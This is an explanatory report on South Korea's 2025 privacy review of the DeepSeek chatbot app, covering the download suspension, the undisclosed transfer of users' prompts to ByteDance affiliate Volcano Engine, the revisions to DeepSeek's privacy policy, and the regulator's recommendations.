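# South Korea's privacy review of DeepSeek, February to April 2025

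## How DeepSeek's app came to be suspended in South Korea

The Chinese artificial intelligence company DeepSeek withdrew its chatbot app, also called DeepSeek, from South Korea's app stores on 15 February 2025. It did so on the advice of the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the country's data protection regulator. In April the PIPC reported that the app had sent users' data abroad without their consent, including their prompts (the text they typed into the chatbot). Downloads resumed on 28 April under a revised privacy policy. Outsiders' knowledge of how DeepSeek handled Korean users' data comes from network traffic, the company's published policies and the PIPC's later compliance checks.

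Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, a Hangzhou-based company, in 2023. It drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a language model that works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek claimed that R1 matched OpenAI's comparable model, o1, and put the cost of training at $5.6 million, whereas Western competitors typically spent hundreds of millions. Within days the app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of the US iOS App Store, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of how regulators around the world responded to the company.

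DeepSeek's app entered the South Korean market on 15 January. By the fourth week of the month, about 1.2 million people there were using it on their smartphones, which put it second to ChatGPT. The PIPC had no count of its own, and this figure is an estimate by the analysis firm Wiseapp Retail, reported in the Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025).

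### The law on sending data abroad

The PIPC, which has nine commissioners, enforces the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA). It sits under the Prime Minister but does its data protection work independently. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023) is an English translation of the law as it stood after a major amendment in March 2023. That amendment added most of the provisions that mattered in the DeepSeek case.

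Article 28-8 starts from a prohibition: a company may not transfer personal data out of the country. "Transfer" here includes storing data on a foreign server and having a foreign contractor process it, as well as giving it to another company. The Act then permits a transfer on any one of five grounds:

1. The user gives separate consent to it.
2. A statute, or a treaty or other international convention, makes special provision for it.
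3. The company needs a contractor abroad to process or store the data in order to conclude and carry out its contract with the user, and it has disclosed the details in its privacy policy or sent them to the user directly.
4. The recipient holds a data protection certification that the PIPC recognises, and has taken the safety measures that go with it.
5. The PIPC has recognised the protection in the destination country as substantially equal to South Korea's.

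A company that relies on consent to send a user's data abroad must first tell the user what data it will send, to which country, when and how, who will receive it, for what purpose and for how long, and how to refuse. If it relies instead on its contract with the user, it must disclose the same details but does not need consent.

The operator of a chatbot that runs on foreign servers could lawfully send prompts to a cloud contractor abroad without anyone's consent, provided that it needed to and disclosed the transfer. A finding that data left the country "without consent" therefore does not by itself establish a breach. That also depends on whether the company disclosed the transfer and whether any other ground applied. Christakis and Raj recount that the PIPC reported that DeepSeek had neither obtained consent nor mentioned the transfers in its policy.

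The privacy policy thus does legal work under PIPA, beyond informing the curious. Under Article 30 a company must state in it:

- why it processes personal data and how long it keeps them;
- which third parties receive the data and which contractors process them, if any;
- how it destroys the data;
- what rights users have and how to exercise them;
- whom to contact about privacy;
- whether it uses tools that collect data automatically, and how to refuse them.

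It must also publish the policy where users can easily find it. DeepSeek's policy at launch was only in Chinese and English and lacked several of these items.

PIPA gives the PIPC two ways to look into a company. One is a formal investigation under Article 63, which the PIPC can open when it finds or suspects a violation, or when someone reports one. It may then demand documents, and if the company withholds them or appears to have broken the law, officials may enter its premises and inspect its records.

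The PIPC can conduct a preliminary inspection under Article 63-2 when none of those triggers is present but the risk of a personal data breach is high and it sees a need to check for weaknesses in advance. The Korean law firm Hwawoo (2023) describes this as a new tool for preventive action. If the PIPC finds a violation, it recommends a plan to correct it, and the company has ten days to say whether it accepts. If the company accepts, the law treats it as having received a binding corrective order. If it refuses, or accepts but does not comply, the PIPC may proceed to the on-site inspection that Article 63 allows.

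### From the first inquiry to the suspension

The PIPC sent an inquiry to DeepSeek's headquarters on 31 January, a little over two weeks after the Korean launch. It used email because the company had no representative in South Korea. The PIPC asked who was responsible for processing personal data, what data the company collected and why, how it collected, used and stored the data, and whether it shared the data. Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek... Official Inquiry Sent to Chinese Headquarters* lists these questions in its coverage of the PIPC's 7 February briefing.

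At that briefing the PIPC urged people to use DeepSeek with caution. It said that while it waited for a reply, it was reviewing the privacy policy and terms of use. It was also working with specialist institutions to set up a realistic environment for using the service, to analyse the data and traffic it transmitted. The PIPC was trying to reach the company through a Korean-Chinese data protection centre in Beijing and had begun consulting the British, French and Irish regulators. It gave no deadline, explaining that replies to such inquiries took about two weeks and usually led to further rounds of questions.

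The PIPC said "this is not an official investigation stage" because it had not yet confirmed any specific risk. The regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, in *Personal Information Protection Committee opened investigation into DeepSeek's data processing practices* (2025), nonetheless lists 7 February as the start of an investigation. That is reasonable in the everyday sense of the word, but under PIPA "investigation" refers to a different procedure with stronger powers.

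On 10 February DeepSeek appointed the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee as its domestic representative in dealings with the PIPC. It also admitted that it had given too little thought to Korean law when it launched the service worldwide, and offered to cooperate. This admission is public only through the PIPC's account, which is reported in Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025), among other sources. According to the same account, the PIPC judged that making the service comply with PIPA would take considerable time. It recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service before making the changes, "to prevent further concerns from spreading". DeepSeek agreed, and the app was removed from the Korean versions of Apple's App Store and Google Play at 6 p.m. on Saturday 15 February.

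The PIPC announced the suspension on Monday 17 February. Nam Seok, who headed its investigation bureau, told reporters that DeepSeek had not properly disclosed how it passed data to third parties and contractors, and that it appeared to collect too much data. Nam also confirmed that DeepSeek had sent user data to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The PIPC did not yet know why DeepSeek was sending the data, according to The Korea Times' *Korean DeepSeek users' data sent to ByteDance*. In April, the PIPC identified the recipient more precisely as Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance.

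The suspension blocked only new downloads. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, and anyone could still use the website. The PIPC asked users not to type personal information into the chatbot until the commission had published its results, and Nam suggested they could delete the app.

The suspension stopped new downloads but left existing users connected. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App 'New Downloads' Suspended... Excessive Personal Data Collection Confirmed* reports Nam's explanation that the company had no appropriate measure it could take for apps already on people's phones, and that the nature of the internet makes blocking difficult. The first reason is not entirely convincing, because the chatbot runs on DeepSeek's servers and an operator can refuse connections from a particular country, even if some users find a way round the block. The pause limited how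 many more people would be exposed but did little for the million or so who already were. Their protection depended on their following the PIPC's advice, and DeepSeek did not block new transfers of prompts to Volcano Engine until 10 April.

### Whether it was a ban

Many accounts describe the suspension as imposed by the South Korean state. DW's *DeepSeek* (2025) reported in its headline that the country "temporarily bans" the app. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission adopted an order temporarily banning DeepSeek* (2025) records a formal order dated 17 February.

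The PIPC describes the suspension differently. In the press release that Fortune (2025) quotes, it "recommended" that DeepSeek suspend its service and DeepSeek "accepted". In its English-language release, which *DeepSeek and privacy* (Chyung and Cho, 2025) reproduces in part, the PIPC presents each step as DeepSeek's own, saying that the company "has temporarily suspended its service" and "plans to resume" it after making improvements.

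The PIPC's version is better supported. The app was withdrawn on 15 February, so an order of 17 February could not have caused the withdrawal; the 17th was only the day of the announcement. The tracker is also inconsistent, since a later entry, Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025), refers to a "voluntary suspension".

The text of PIPA also suggests that the PIPC did not order the February pause. The PIPC can order a company that has broken the law to suspend its processing of personal data (Article 64) or to stop transferring it abroad (Article 28-9). Either order would have applied to existing users' data, which the pause did not affect. A recommendation that a company accepts can also become an order, but only if it follows from the findings of a preliminary inspection. The PIPC issued recommendations of that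 kind in April. In February it was still gathering the facts, so its advice to pause did not have the force of an order.

On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued a binding order prohibiting DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data, which also covered the website and people who had already registered. A day earlier, DeepSeek had told the Garante that it had removed its app from Italian app stores and that EU data protection law did not apply to it. That removal seems at odds with the PIPC's remark that it knew of no other country where DeepSeek had suspended its service voluntarily. South Korea may, more narrowly, have been the first place where the company did so in agreement with a regulator.

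The actual bans in South Korea at the time came from other institutions and covered only their own staff and equipment, not private citizens' downloads. The foreign and defence ministries were among the first to impose them. Hyundai, Samsung Electronics and the four largest banking groups also kept DeepSeek off work computers or networks, The Korea Times reported.

The suspension was voluntary only in a loose sense. The PIPC, which recommended it, could open a formal investigation, order a halt to processing and impose a surcharge of up to 3% of a company's sales for unlawful transfers abroad. Nam was by then saying that PIPA prohibits the transfer to ByteDance. On a strict reading, that was already enough for a formal investigation, because Article 63 allows one when a violation is suspected, and preliminary inspections are meant for cases without a suspected violation. The PIPC still kept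 to the gentler preliminary inspection, and DeepSeek had good reason to avoid a formal investigation.

Because the PIPC had not ordered the suspension, DeepSeek did not legally need its permission to return the app to the stores and could have done so at any time. The PIPC would then have started a formal investigation or issued an order under powers it had not yet used. When the PIPC said that the service would resume "after improvements", it was describing an understanding with the company, backed by the prospect of such formal action.

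In late March, the PIPC's chair, Ko Hak-soo, could say only that DeepSeek intended to comply with Korean law and that the date of its return was undecided, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws*. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek resumed downloads on 28 April, five days after the PIPC approved the results of its inspection.

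In practice, the length of the pause depended largely on how fast the PIPC worked. In February it had told reporters to expect a quicker review than its last one of this kind, which had taken about five months. That was a preliminary inspection in 2024 of six AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. This time it had only one company to examine, and its staff had experience from the earlier inspection. The PIPC published its results on 24 April, less than ten weeks after the app had left the stores.

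## What the inspection found about data sent to Volcano Engine

In April, the PIPC reported that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to ByteDance's cloud affiliate, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology. Security companies had already recorded the app contacting Volcano Engine's servers, but the data they described concerned users' devices and behaviour in the app, not their prompts. Unlike those companies, the PIPC had DeepSeek's answers to its questions.

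### How analysts traced the app's traffic

While a user chats with an app, the app may be exchanging data with servers belonging to several companies. To find out which ones, an analyst runs the app on a test device and directs its traffic through a proxy, a program that records each message before passing it on. Most of the traffic is encrypted, so the analyst installs a certificate that makes the app accept the proxy as the intended server. Some apps reject unfamiliar certificates, so the analyst has to alter them while they are running to skip the check. The recording contains each message and the address it went to, and public registers help to identify the organisation behind that address.

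SecurityScorecard's *A Deep Peek at DeepSeek* describes how the security company's researchers tested version 1.0.8 of the Android app on a simulated Pixel 9 Pro phone. The app shut down when it detected their debugging tools, and they had to work around this. They recorded repeated connections to three addresses at volces.com and volceapplog.com, both Volcano Engine domains. The app's code also contained ByteDance software for monitoring performance, logging errors and changing the app's settings remotely. The researchers inferred from the code that details of users' devices and behaviour were "likely" going to ByteDance's servers. They found no malicious behaviour, and the app stayed within the permissions it had requested.

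NowSecure (2025), a company that tests mobile apps, ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real devices and published its results on 6 February. It listed 28 addresses that the app contacted. Twelve belong to DeepSeek, ten to Volcano Engine, and the other six to Intercom (customer messaging), Sentry (error reports) and a device-profiling service at fengkongcloud.com. The Volcano Engine addresses have names such as "device_register", "app_log" and "performance", which suggest routine monitoring of the app. The "chat/completion" address, whose name suggests that it handled prompts, is on DeepSeek's own domain.

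Device data can still reveal a good deal. NowSecure's founder, Andrew Hoog, told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the app came close to "advanced device fingerprinting", which means recognising a device by its combination of characteristics. The app tracked the device's name, which on many iPhones includes the owner's name by default. In an example from NowSecure, two people ask the same question about nanoparticles. One looks like a student writing a paper, while the other is using a new iPad on FirstNet, the American network for emergency services, and might interest a spy. NowSecure also found that the app sent some device data to fengkongcloud.com without encryption, so anyone able to monitor the network could read it.

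Both companies sell security services, and their reports also advertise those services. But the lists of addresses are good evidence, because anyone with the same version of the app could repeat the tests. On 9 February, South Korea's National Intelligence Service warned that the app collected too much personal data and could communicate with Chinese companies' servers. It named volceapplog.com, a domain that also appears in SecurityScorecard's recordings.

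The location of these servers is less certain than their ownership. NowSecure traced one Volcano Engine address, apmplus.volces.com, to a server in the United States on the network of Level 3, an American telecommunications company. SecurityScorecard placed the same address on the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom. Both could be right, since large online services often answer from different servers depending on where the user is. SecurityScorecard may also have made a mistake when converting at least one internet address from another notation. It lists 45.8.229.52, while NowSecure's American address is 8.45.52.229, which has the same numbers with the first two swapped and the last two swapped. The two companies had therefore probably reached the same server.

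Who controls a server matters more for users' privacy than where it is. NowSecure points out that a Chinese company can run a server in the United States and still access the data from China.

### What the PIPC established

The PIPC had confirmed no specific risk by 7 February. Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* reports that by 17 February the PIPC's own analysis had confirmed some of the problems with "third-party communication functions" that the media had raised. At a briefing that day, Nam Seok confirmed the transfer to ByteDance but did not disclose what data it involved. According to The Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance*, the PIPC said that ByteDance received information "when users accessed DeepSeek". That fits the automatic monitoring that NowSecure had recorded, but it was not yet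 a finding about prompts.

On 27 March the PIPC's chair, Ko Hak-soo, said that the data had gone to "ByteDance's cloud servers" and that the PIPC was still looking into the details, Asia Business Daily reported. The PIPC had been sure of a link to ByteDance since February, and in April it identified Volcano Engine as the company involved and specified what data it had received.

Press reports of the PIPC's briefings do not give the devices, app versions or server addresses used in its test, so outsiders cannot repeat it as they could NowSecure's. The PIPC also had documents on overseas transfers that Nam said DeepSeek had handed over, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). DeepSeek also acknowledged sending data to Volcano Engine. This admission is stronger evidence of these transfers than a traffic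 recording, because a recording made on a phone misses anything that DeepSeek's servers later pass on to another company. The admission is public only through the PIPC, as DeepSeek did not comment on the findings when they came out.

The Radio Free Asia article *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that the PIPC found DeepSeek had sent personal data, without consent or disclosure, to three companies in China and one in the United States between 15 January and 15 February. One of the Chinese companies, Volcano Engine, received users' prompts and information about their devices, networks and apps.

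Reports differ on the number of recipients. MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025), a summary of the PIPC's Korean statement, gives "four to five companies". Four is the better figure because Korea JoongAng Daily also gives it and Radio Free Asia's breakdown by country adds up to it, while MLex offers no breakdown.

These four do not quite match the companies NowSecure listed. Besides DeepSeek itself, it listed two Chinese recipients (Volcano Engine and the operator of fengkongcloud.com) and two American ones (Intercom and Sentry). The PIPC may have counted differently, tested another version of the app, or learned from DeepSeek's documents of a recipient that no phone contacted directly.

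The transfers may have affected fewer people than the estimated 1.5 million users. Radio Free Asia attributes the estimate to the PIPC and explains that it is based on about 50,000 daily users over one month. Multiplying 50,000 by 30 days gives 1.5 million, but this counts someone who used the app on ten days ten times. On these figures, the true number could be anywhere from 50,000, if the same people used the app every day, to 1.5 million, if nobody used it on more than one day.

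The figure of 50,000 daily users is also hard to reconcile with Wiseapp Retail's estimate of 1.2 million users in the fourth week of January, because it allows for at most 350,000 different people in a week. At least one estimate must be very inaccurate, unless they measure different things.

### Whether Volcano Engine needed the prompts

DeepSeek told the PIPC that Volcano Engine, though affiliated with ByteDance, was a separate legal entity with no part in ByteDance's operations. It said it used Volcano Engine's cloud service to fix security weaknesses and improve the app's interface and user experience. It also assured the PIPC that the data would be used only to run and improve the service, not for marketing.

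The point about separate entities is a partly valid objection to the PIPC's statement in February that the data had gone to "ByteDance". Neither the PIPC nor the security companies published evidence that TikTok or any other ByteDance business received it. But a parent company can usually direct its affiliates, so legal separation gives limited reassurance about who could access the data. It also does not help DeepSeek under PIPA, whose rules on overseas transfers cover transfers to contractors too.

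According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*, the PIPC replied that improving security and the interface did not require sending what users had typed. This matters legally because DeepSeek had no consent, and its contract with users would justify only necessary transfers.

The PIPC has the stronger argument. Device and app data are useful for the purposes DeepSeek gave. For example, a developer who wants to know why a screen loads slowly on certain phones needs the type of phone and the version of the app, but the text of a conversation would seldom help. In the published accounts, DeepSeek does not argue that some prompts make an app crash or that reading prompts helps to detect attacks. Those reasons would justify sending only a selection of prompts, and the PIPC objected to the transfer of entire prompts, according to Korea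 JoongAng Daily. DeepSeek then stopped sending them and kept running the chatbot, which suggests that the service had not depended on the transfers.

The PIPC objected to the lack of disclosure and consent, not to the use of foreign servers. At the April briefing, Nam said that ChatGPT and other chatbots also send data abroad, but that DeepSeek, unlike them, had neither told its users nor obtained their permission. The PIPC made the same complaint about DeepSeek's transfers to a recipient in the United States.

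### The path of a prompt

When someone in Seoul typed a question into the iPhone app in early February 2025, the app sent the text over an encrypted connection to DeepSeek, which stored users' data in China, according to its privacy policy. The PIPC's findings indicate that Volcano Engine also received the text. The published evidence does not show whether the phone sent it there directly or DeepSeek's servers forwarded it. Other companies received information about the phone, as the table shows.

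| Recipient | Data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | The prompt, chat history and login details | Addresses listed by NowSecure |
| Volcano Engine | The prompt; device, network and app information | The PIPC's findings; NowSecure and SecurityScorecard also recorded connections |
| Operator of fengkongcloud.com | Device profile, including language settings | Traffic recorded by NowSecure |
| Intercom | Interface settings, such as colour scheme and text direction | Traffic recorded by NowSecure |
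| Sentry | Not specified, but the service collects error reports | Address listed by NowSecure |

No published evidence places the text of the prompt with the last three companies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the first step, from the user to DeepSeek, counts as a transfer, since the user gives the data directly to a company abroad. *DeepSeek and the China data question*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asks whether European regulators' use of the term is "legally precise or conceptually confused". The PIPC's finding about Volcano Engine does not depend on the answer, because in that case the data reached a second company that the user had no dealings with.

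DeepSeek later blocked the transfer of new prompts to Volcano Engine. Korea JoongAng Daily, Radio Free Asia and GDN Online date the block to 10 April, and GDN Online takes the date from the PIPC's statement. Asia Business Daily gives 10 March, probably in error. The April date also fits better with Ko's remark on 27 March that the PIPC was still investigating the flow of data. If it is correct, the transfers could have continued for almost eight weeks after the app left the stores.

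From then on, prompts from users in South Korea still went to DeepSeek but, according to the company, no longer to Volcano Engine. It is unclear how far the PIPC tested this. GDN Online writes that DeepSeek "told the agency" about the block, while Radio Free Asia writes that the PIPC "confirmed" it. The block covered only the content of prompts, so Volcano Engine could still receive device, network and app information. It also didn't apply to prompts already sent, and the PIPC separately told DeepSeek to have those deleted.

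### Use of the data and access by the Chinese state

A recording of the app's traffic cannot show whether Volcano Engine deleted users' prompts within minutes, kept them for years or analysed them. DeepSeek said the data was used only to run and improve the service. This may be true, but testing it would require access to Volcano Engine's own systems and records, and none of the published accounts mentions the PIPC having such access.

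The same gap affects claims about the Chinese state. On 16 April, a committee of the US House of Representatives alleged that DeepSeek was passing American users' data to the Chinese Communist Party through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company. SecurityScorecard also raised concerns about data going to domains linked to state-owned entities. A state-owned network may well make surveillance easier, but it can carry data without anyone reading it, particularly when the data is encrypted. A connection to such a network therefore does not show that any official saw a user's prompts, though the lack of such evidence does not rule it out.

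The Chinese government responded to the PIPC's announcements twice. On 17 February Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said countries should not "overstretch the concept of security" or politicise trade and technology, The Korea Times reported. South Korea's foreign ministry said Beijing had made no official complaint. On 24 April Guo said China had never required companies or individuals "to collect or store data through illegal means" and never would, according to Al Jazeera's *DeepSeek transferred data without consent, South Korean watchdog says*.

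The PIPC had not accused the Chinese government of ordering the transfers, so Guo was denying a charge that was not in its findings. Guo's statement also leaves open whether the authorities could obtain the data by means that are legal in China, the risk NowSecure had raised in February.

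## What DeepSeek's privacy policy said before and after the review

When DeepSeek's app launched in South Korea, its privacy policy did not disclose that users' data was being sent to Volcano Engine. The policy also listed users' typing rhythm among the data collected, though the company later said it had never collected it. DeepSeek removed the typing clause in February 2025. In April, it published its first policy in Korean, which disclosed the overseas recipients of users' data.

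### The versions

DeepSeek replaced its launch policy after about a month, on 14 February, the day before the app left the Korean stores. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek, Partial Change in Privacy Policy... Chinese Data Storage Remains Unchanged* reports that the revision removed the typing clause and added terms for users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The revision contained nothing specific to South Korea, although the PIPC had sent the company its questions two weeks earlier.

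DeepSeek sent the PIPC a new draft on 28 March. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that DeepSeek only submitted the text that month and promised to release a Korean version when the service relaunched. That fits Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Publishes Korean Privacy Policy... App Downloads Yet to Resume*, which dates the publication to 28 April. GRC Report's *PIPC Calls for Changes to DeepSeek’s Privacy Practices* (2025) instead describes the March draft as an update that provided a Korean version, which could suggest that users were already able to read it. Press accounts describe the draft only in outline, so it is unclear how much DeepSeek changed before publishing it.

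Before South Korea got its own version of the policy, DeepSeek had released the European terms and, in March, a Japanese-language policy.

### What changed for Korean users

The table compares the launch policy with the Korean version. The last column's entries on deletion and security come from descriptions of the March draft.

| Point | Launch policy | Korean version, 28 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
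| Language | Chinese and English | Korean |
| Deletion of data | Required details missing | Procedures explained |
| Security measures | Required details missing | Safeguards explained |
| Data protection officer | No name or contact details | Not reported |
| Recipients abroad | Not disclosed | Three companies in China and one in the United States; users may refuse |
| Provisions for South Korea | None | A separate annex |

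The PIPC objected to the gaps in the first five rows. The lack of a Korean version mattered most in practice, because Korean users who read neither Chinese nor English could not read any of the policy. DeepSeek later translated it, but in September 2026 the PIPC reported that the company had answered a privacy enquiry from South Korea in Chinese, according to NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026).

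The launch policy may have covered deletion and security vaguely rather than not at all. In the 14 February text, DeepSeek (2025) wrote that it and its service providers would perform "the necessary procedures" to destroy or anonymise personal data once DeepSeek no longer needed it. It also promised "commercially reasonable" security measures but gave no examples. If the launch policy had similar wording, the PIPC evidently did not think it was enough. That would be a fair reading of PIPA, because users could not tell from the wording how long deletion would take or who checked that contractors had done it.

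The February policy gave a general email address and a "Contact us" link for questions and complaints, but did not identify a responsible officer. GRC Report lists retention, processing methods, destruction procedures and safeguards among the subjects that the March draft explained better. GRC Report does not mention an officer's contact details, so it is unclear whether the draft added them.

### Overseas recipients and the right to refuse

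The launch policy did not mention the transfers to other companies. In the February revision, DeepSeek said that it stored data on servers in China and shared data with "service providers" and companies in its corporate group. This arguably covered the transfers in general terms, since a cloud contractor such as Volcano Engine would count as a service provider, but it lacked the details that PIPA requires.

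The Korean version listed four recipients. Their number and countries match the PIPC's findings, so they are probably the same companies. DeepSeek also told users they could refuse the transfers and gave an email address for doing so.

The right to refuse is weaker than the "proper consent" that GRC Report says DeepSeek changed its practices to ensure. A company that needs consent must wait for the user to agree before sending data, but under a right to refuse it can send the data unless the user objects, and many users will never learn that they can. Instead of consent, DeepSeek seems to have relied on PIPA's exception for necessary contractors. If so, the new policy could make necessary transfers lawful without consent from then on, but not the transfer of prompts that Volcano Engine did not need.

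Refusing could at most stop DeepSeek from passing users' data to other companies. It could not keep a prompt out of China, because DeepSeek itself stores users' data there. In the February text, DeepSeek warned that exercising certain rights might affect a user's access to "some or all" of the service's features.

### The Korean annex and the 2026 revision

In the February text, DeepSeek told users that they "may have certain rights" depending on where they lived. The policy had a separate section for Europeans but not for South Koreans, who had to work out for themselves which rights applied. The April version added an annex for South Koreans, in which DeepSeek promised to process their data "in compliance with the Personal Information Protection Act of Korea", as quoted in Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025). The commitment doesn't show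 that DeepSeek complied, but it is useful because it makes it harder for the company to argue later that Korean law does not apply to it, as it had told the Italian regulator about EU law.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek has since changed the annex. Its English policy of 10 February 2026 includes regional terms only for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom (DeepSeek, 2026). However, DeepSeek had published the Korean terms in the Korean version, which need not match the English one, so they may still be in place.

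The 2026 text has other changes relevant to the Korean case. DeepSeek added "foundation model training and optimization" to the work that companies in its group do with users' data. In its 2025 European terms, it had written that data might reach China through either "direct provision" by the user or a "transfer". In 2026 it wrote that it "directly" collects, processes and stores the data in China. The new wording favours the view that a prompt sent from a user to DeepSeek is not an overseas transfer, but that question is legally disputed and a company cannot settle it by how it words its policy.

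### The keystroke clause

At launch, DeepSeek listed "keystroke patterns or rhythms" among the technical information it collected, alongside the device model and IP address. ExpressVPN, which sells privacy software, quotes the passage. The phrase refers to how someone types, such as how long they pause between keys, rather than the words they type. DeepSeek needs the words of a prompt to answer it, but not the typing rhythm. Asia Business Daily explains that typing patterns can help identify a person and possibly infer their passwords.

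Some writers treated the clause as a discovery about the app. Tom's Guide's *DeepSeek AI collects your keystrokes and may never delete them* said that DeepSeek "has now been found to be collecting" huge amounts of data, and cited the policy. ExpressVPN claimed under the heading "Keystroke tracking" that DeepSeek logs everything a user types, but the passage it quoted was about prompts, uploaded files and chat history, which any chatbot that saves conversations keeps.

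A statement by South Korea's National Intelligence Service carries more weight. On 9 February, after a technical check, the agency said that DeepSeek collects keyboard patterns that can identify users, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kimchi Origin*. If the agency's staff saw typing data leave a phone, that would contradict DeepSeek's later denial. But the press account does not explain how the agency reached its conclusion, and the agency may have relied on DeepSeek's privacy policy, which still contained the clause on that date.

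DeepSeek told the PIPC that it had never collected this information in any country, and that it had written the clause while preparing the service, before deciding what data to collect. This is plausible, since a company may draft its policy broadly to cover features it might add later. But a company that had collected the data and later regretted it would have reason to give the same explanation. Asia Business Daily and Korea JoongAng Daily both report the denial as DeepSeek's own account, not as something the PIPC had tested. The deletion of the clause does not help show whether the denial is true, because DeepSeek would have had reason to delete it in either case.

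An analyst would have to check the launch version's code for a function that times key presses, and its traffic for the results, to find out whether the app collected this data. Finding them would show that it did, but finding nothing would be weaker evidence that it didn't, because the app might collect the data only on some devices or after a remote change to its settings, and the website might behave differently.

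The clause does prove what DeepSeek told its users, which matters under PIPA whatever the app was doing. Either the company was collecting more data than it needed, or it had misinformed users about what it collected. DeepSeek also sent data to Volcano Engine without disclosing the transfers. Readers therefore could not rely on the launch policy to know what the app collected or where the data went.

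Other companies' practices have also diverged from their privacy policies. In its 2026 follow-up to an evaluation of privacy policies, the PIPC found cases where the stated basis for processing data partly differed from actual practice, according to NewsTomato, which does not name the companies.

In both the February 2025 and the 2026 versions of its privacy policy, DeepSeek reserved the right to share users' data with law enforcement agencies and public authorities if it believed in good faith that this was necessary for certain purposes. DeepSeek had thus given users notice that the Chinese authorities might obtain their prompts, but the clause is not evidence that this ever happened.

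### Training on users' prompts

DeepSeek used what people typed to develop and train its models. The PIPC did not object to the practice itself, which is common among AI companies, but said DeepSeek had not explained it well enough in its policy or terms of service and had given users no way to opt out. The February revision did not add an opt-out. Users who refused to allow the company's uses of their data could "provide feedback" by email, but DeepSeek did not promise that it would then stop.

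DeepSeek introduced an opt-out on 17 March, after the PIPC had raised the problem. According to Asia Business Daily, it lets users have their input deleted and keep it out of AI training. It protects only users who opt out. People who had used the app since its launch had gone two months without this choice, and deleting their stored prompts would not remove the prompts' influence from any model already trained on them.

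According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the PIPC said that DeepSeek, unlike its peers, had offered no opt-out. This overstates what some of those peers offered. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of leading AI developers' privacy policies, found that OpenAI and Microsoft offered ways to opt out, while Google and Meta said they could train on chatbot conversations and gave users no clear way to refuse. Anthropic trained on users' conversations only if they had opted in, but announced in August 2025 that it would switch to an opt-out. Although these findings may not apply to each company's Korean terms, they suggest that DeepSeek's launch policy fell short of the industry's better policies but was not uniquely bad.

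Anyone with an account can check that an opt-out exists, but it is much harder to verify that DeepSeek excludes those users' prompts from its training data, since that happens on its own computers. A correct description of the setting in the policy is not evidence that DeepSeek excludes them.

### Children under 14

DeepSeek said that it did not collect personal data from children under 14, but the PIPC found that the company did not check users' ages at sign-up. In the February policy, the company said only that its services were "not aimed at" children under 14 and that it did not "actively collect" their data, which could be true even if many of them used the app. Users aged 14 to 17 were supposed to read and agree to the policy with a parent or guardian.

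DeepSeek added an age check during the PIPC's inspection. In its April policy, DeepSeek said it "does not provide services to" children under 14, in Asia Business Daily's English translation. This is firmer than the February wording, though some of the difference may come from translation. The 2026 English policy is looser again, as its clause on children no longer gives an age and DeepSeek says only that it does not "knowingly" process children's data.

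The press accounts do not describe how the age check works. If the app only asks for a date of birth, a child can get past it by entering a false one. Checking an identity document would be more reliable, but DeepSeek would have to collect more sensitive information from everyone else.

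## The recommendations, the return of the app and the later checks

The PIPC's commissioners decided the DeepSeek case at a plenary meeting on 23 April 2025, and the PIPC announced the outcome the next day. It did not fine the company. It made seven recommendations, which Asia Business Daily lists. Three were corrective recommendations, which the PIPC uses for clear breaches of the law:

- establish a legal basis for sending personal data overseas;
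- immediately destroy the prompts already sent to Volcano Engine;
- make the service transparent by publishing the privacy policy in Korean.

The other four were improvement recommendations, for matters where a breach was less clear:

- follow the stricter protection measures recommended to major AI companies in 2024;
- look for data collected from children and destroy it;
- improve security across all systems that process personal data;
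- appoint a domestic representative.

According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the 2024 measures require companies to delete pages that expose resident registration numbers, phone numbers or bank details, and to disclose clearly how they process users' data when training AI.

According to MLex's summary of the PIPC's statement, the deletion recommendation applied to prompts. Christakis and Raj describe it more broadly, writing that DeepSeek had to delete "previously transferred data". On MLex's account, Volcano Engine could keep the device, network and app information it had received, and the recommendation did not cover data held by the other three recipients.

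The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek appoint a domestic representative, although the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee had represented the company in its dealings with the PIPC since February. The PIPC probably wanted a standing representative whom users could contact too. Under PIPA, a domestic representative handles users' complaints, reports data breaches and supplies documents that the PIPC demands. If the representative breaks the law in doing so, PIPA treats the violation as the foreign company's own. PIPA requires only foreign companies above certain thresholds to appoint a representative, which may explain why the PIPC did not treat DeepSeek's lack of one as a clear violation.

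### How the recommendations became binding

On 24 April none of the seven recommendations was binding yet, although Korea JoongAng Daily wrote in its headline that the PIPC had "ordered" changes. DeepSeek had the usual ten days to accept the corrective recommendations. If it accepted them, they would count as a corrective order. It then had to report to the PIPC within 60 days on what it had done about both the corrective and the improvement recommendations, and the PIPC would check the results at least twice.

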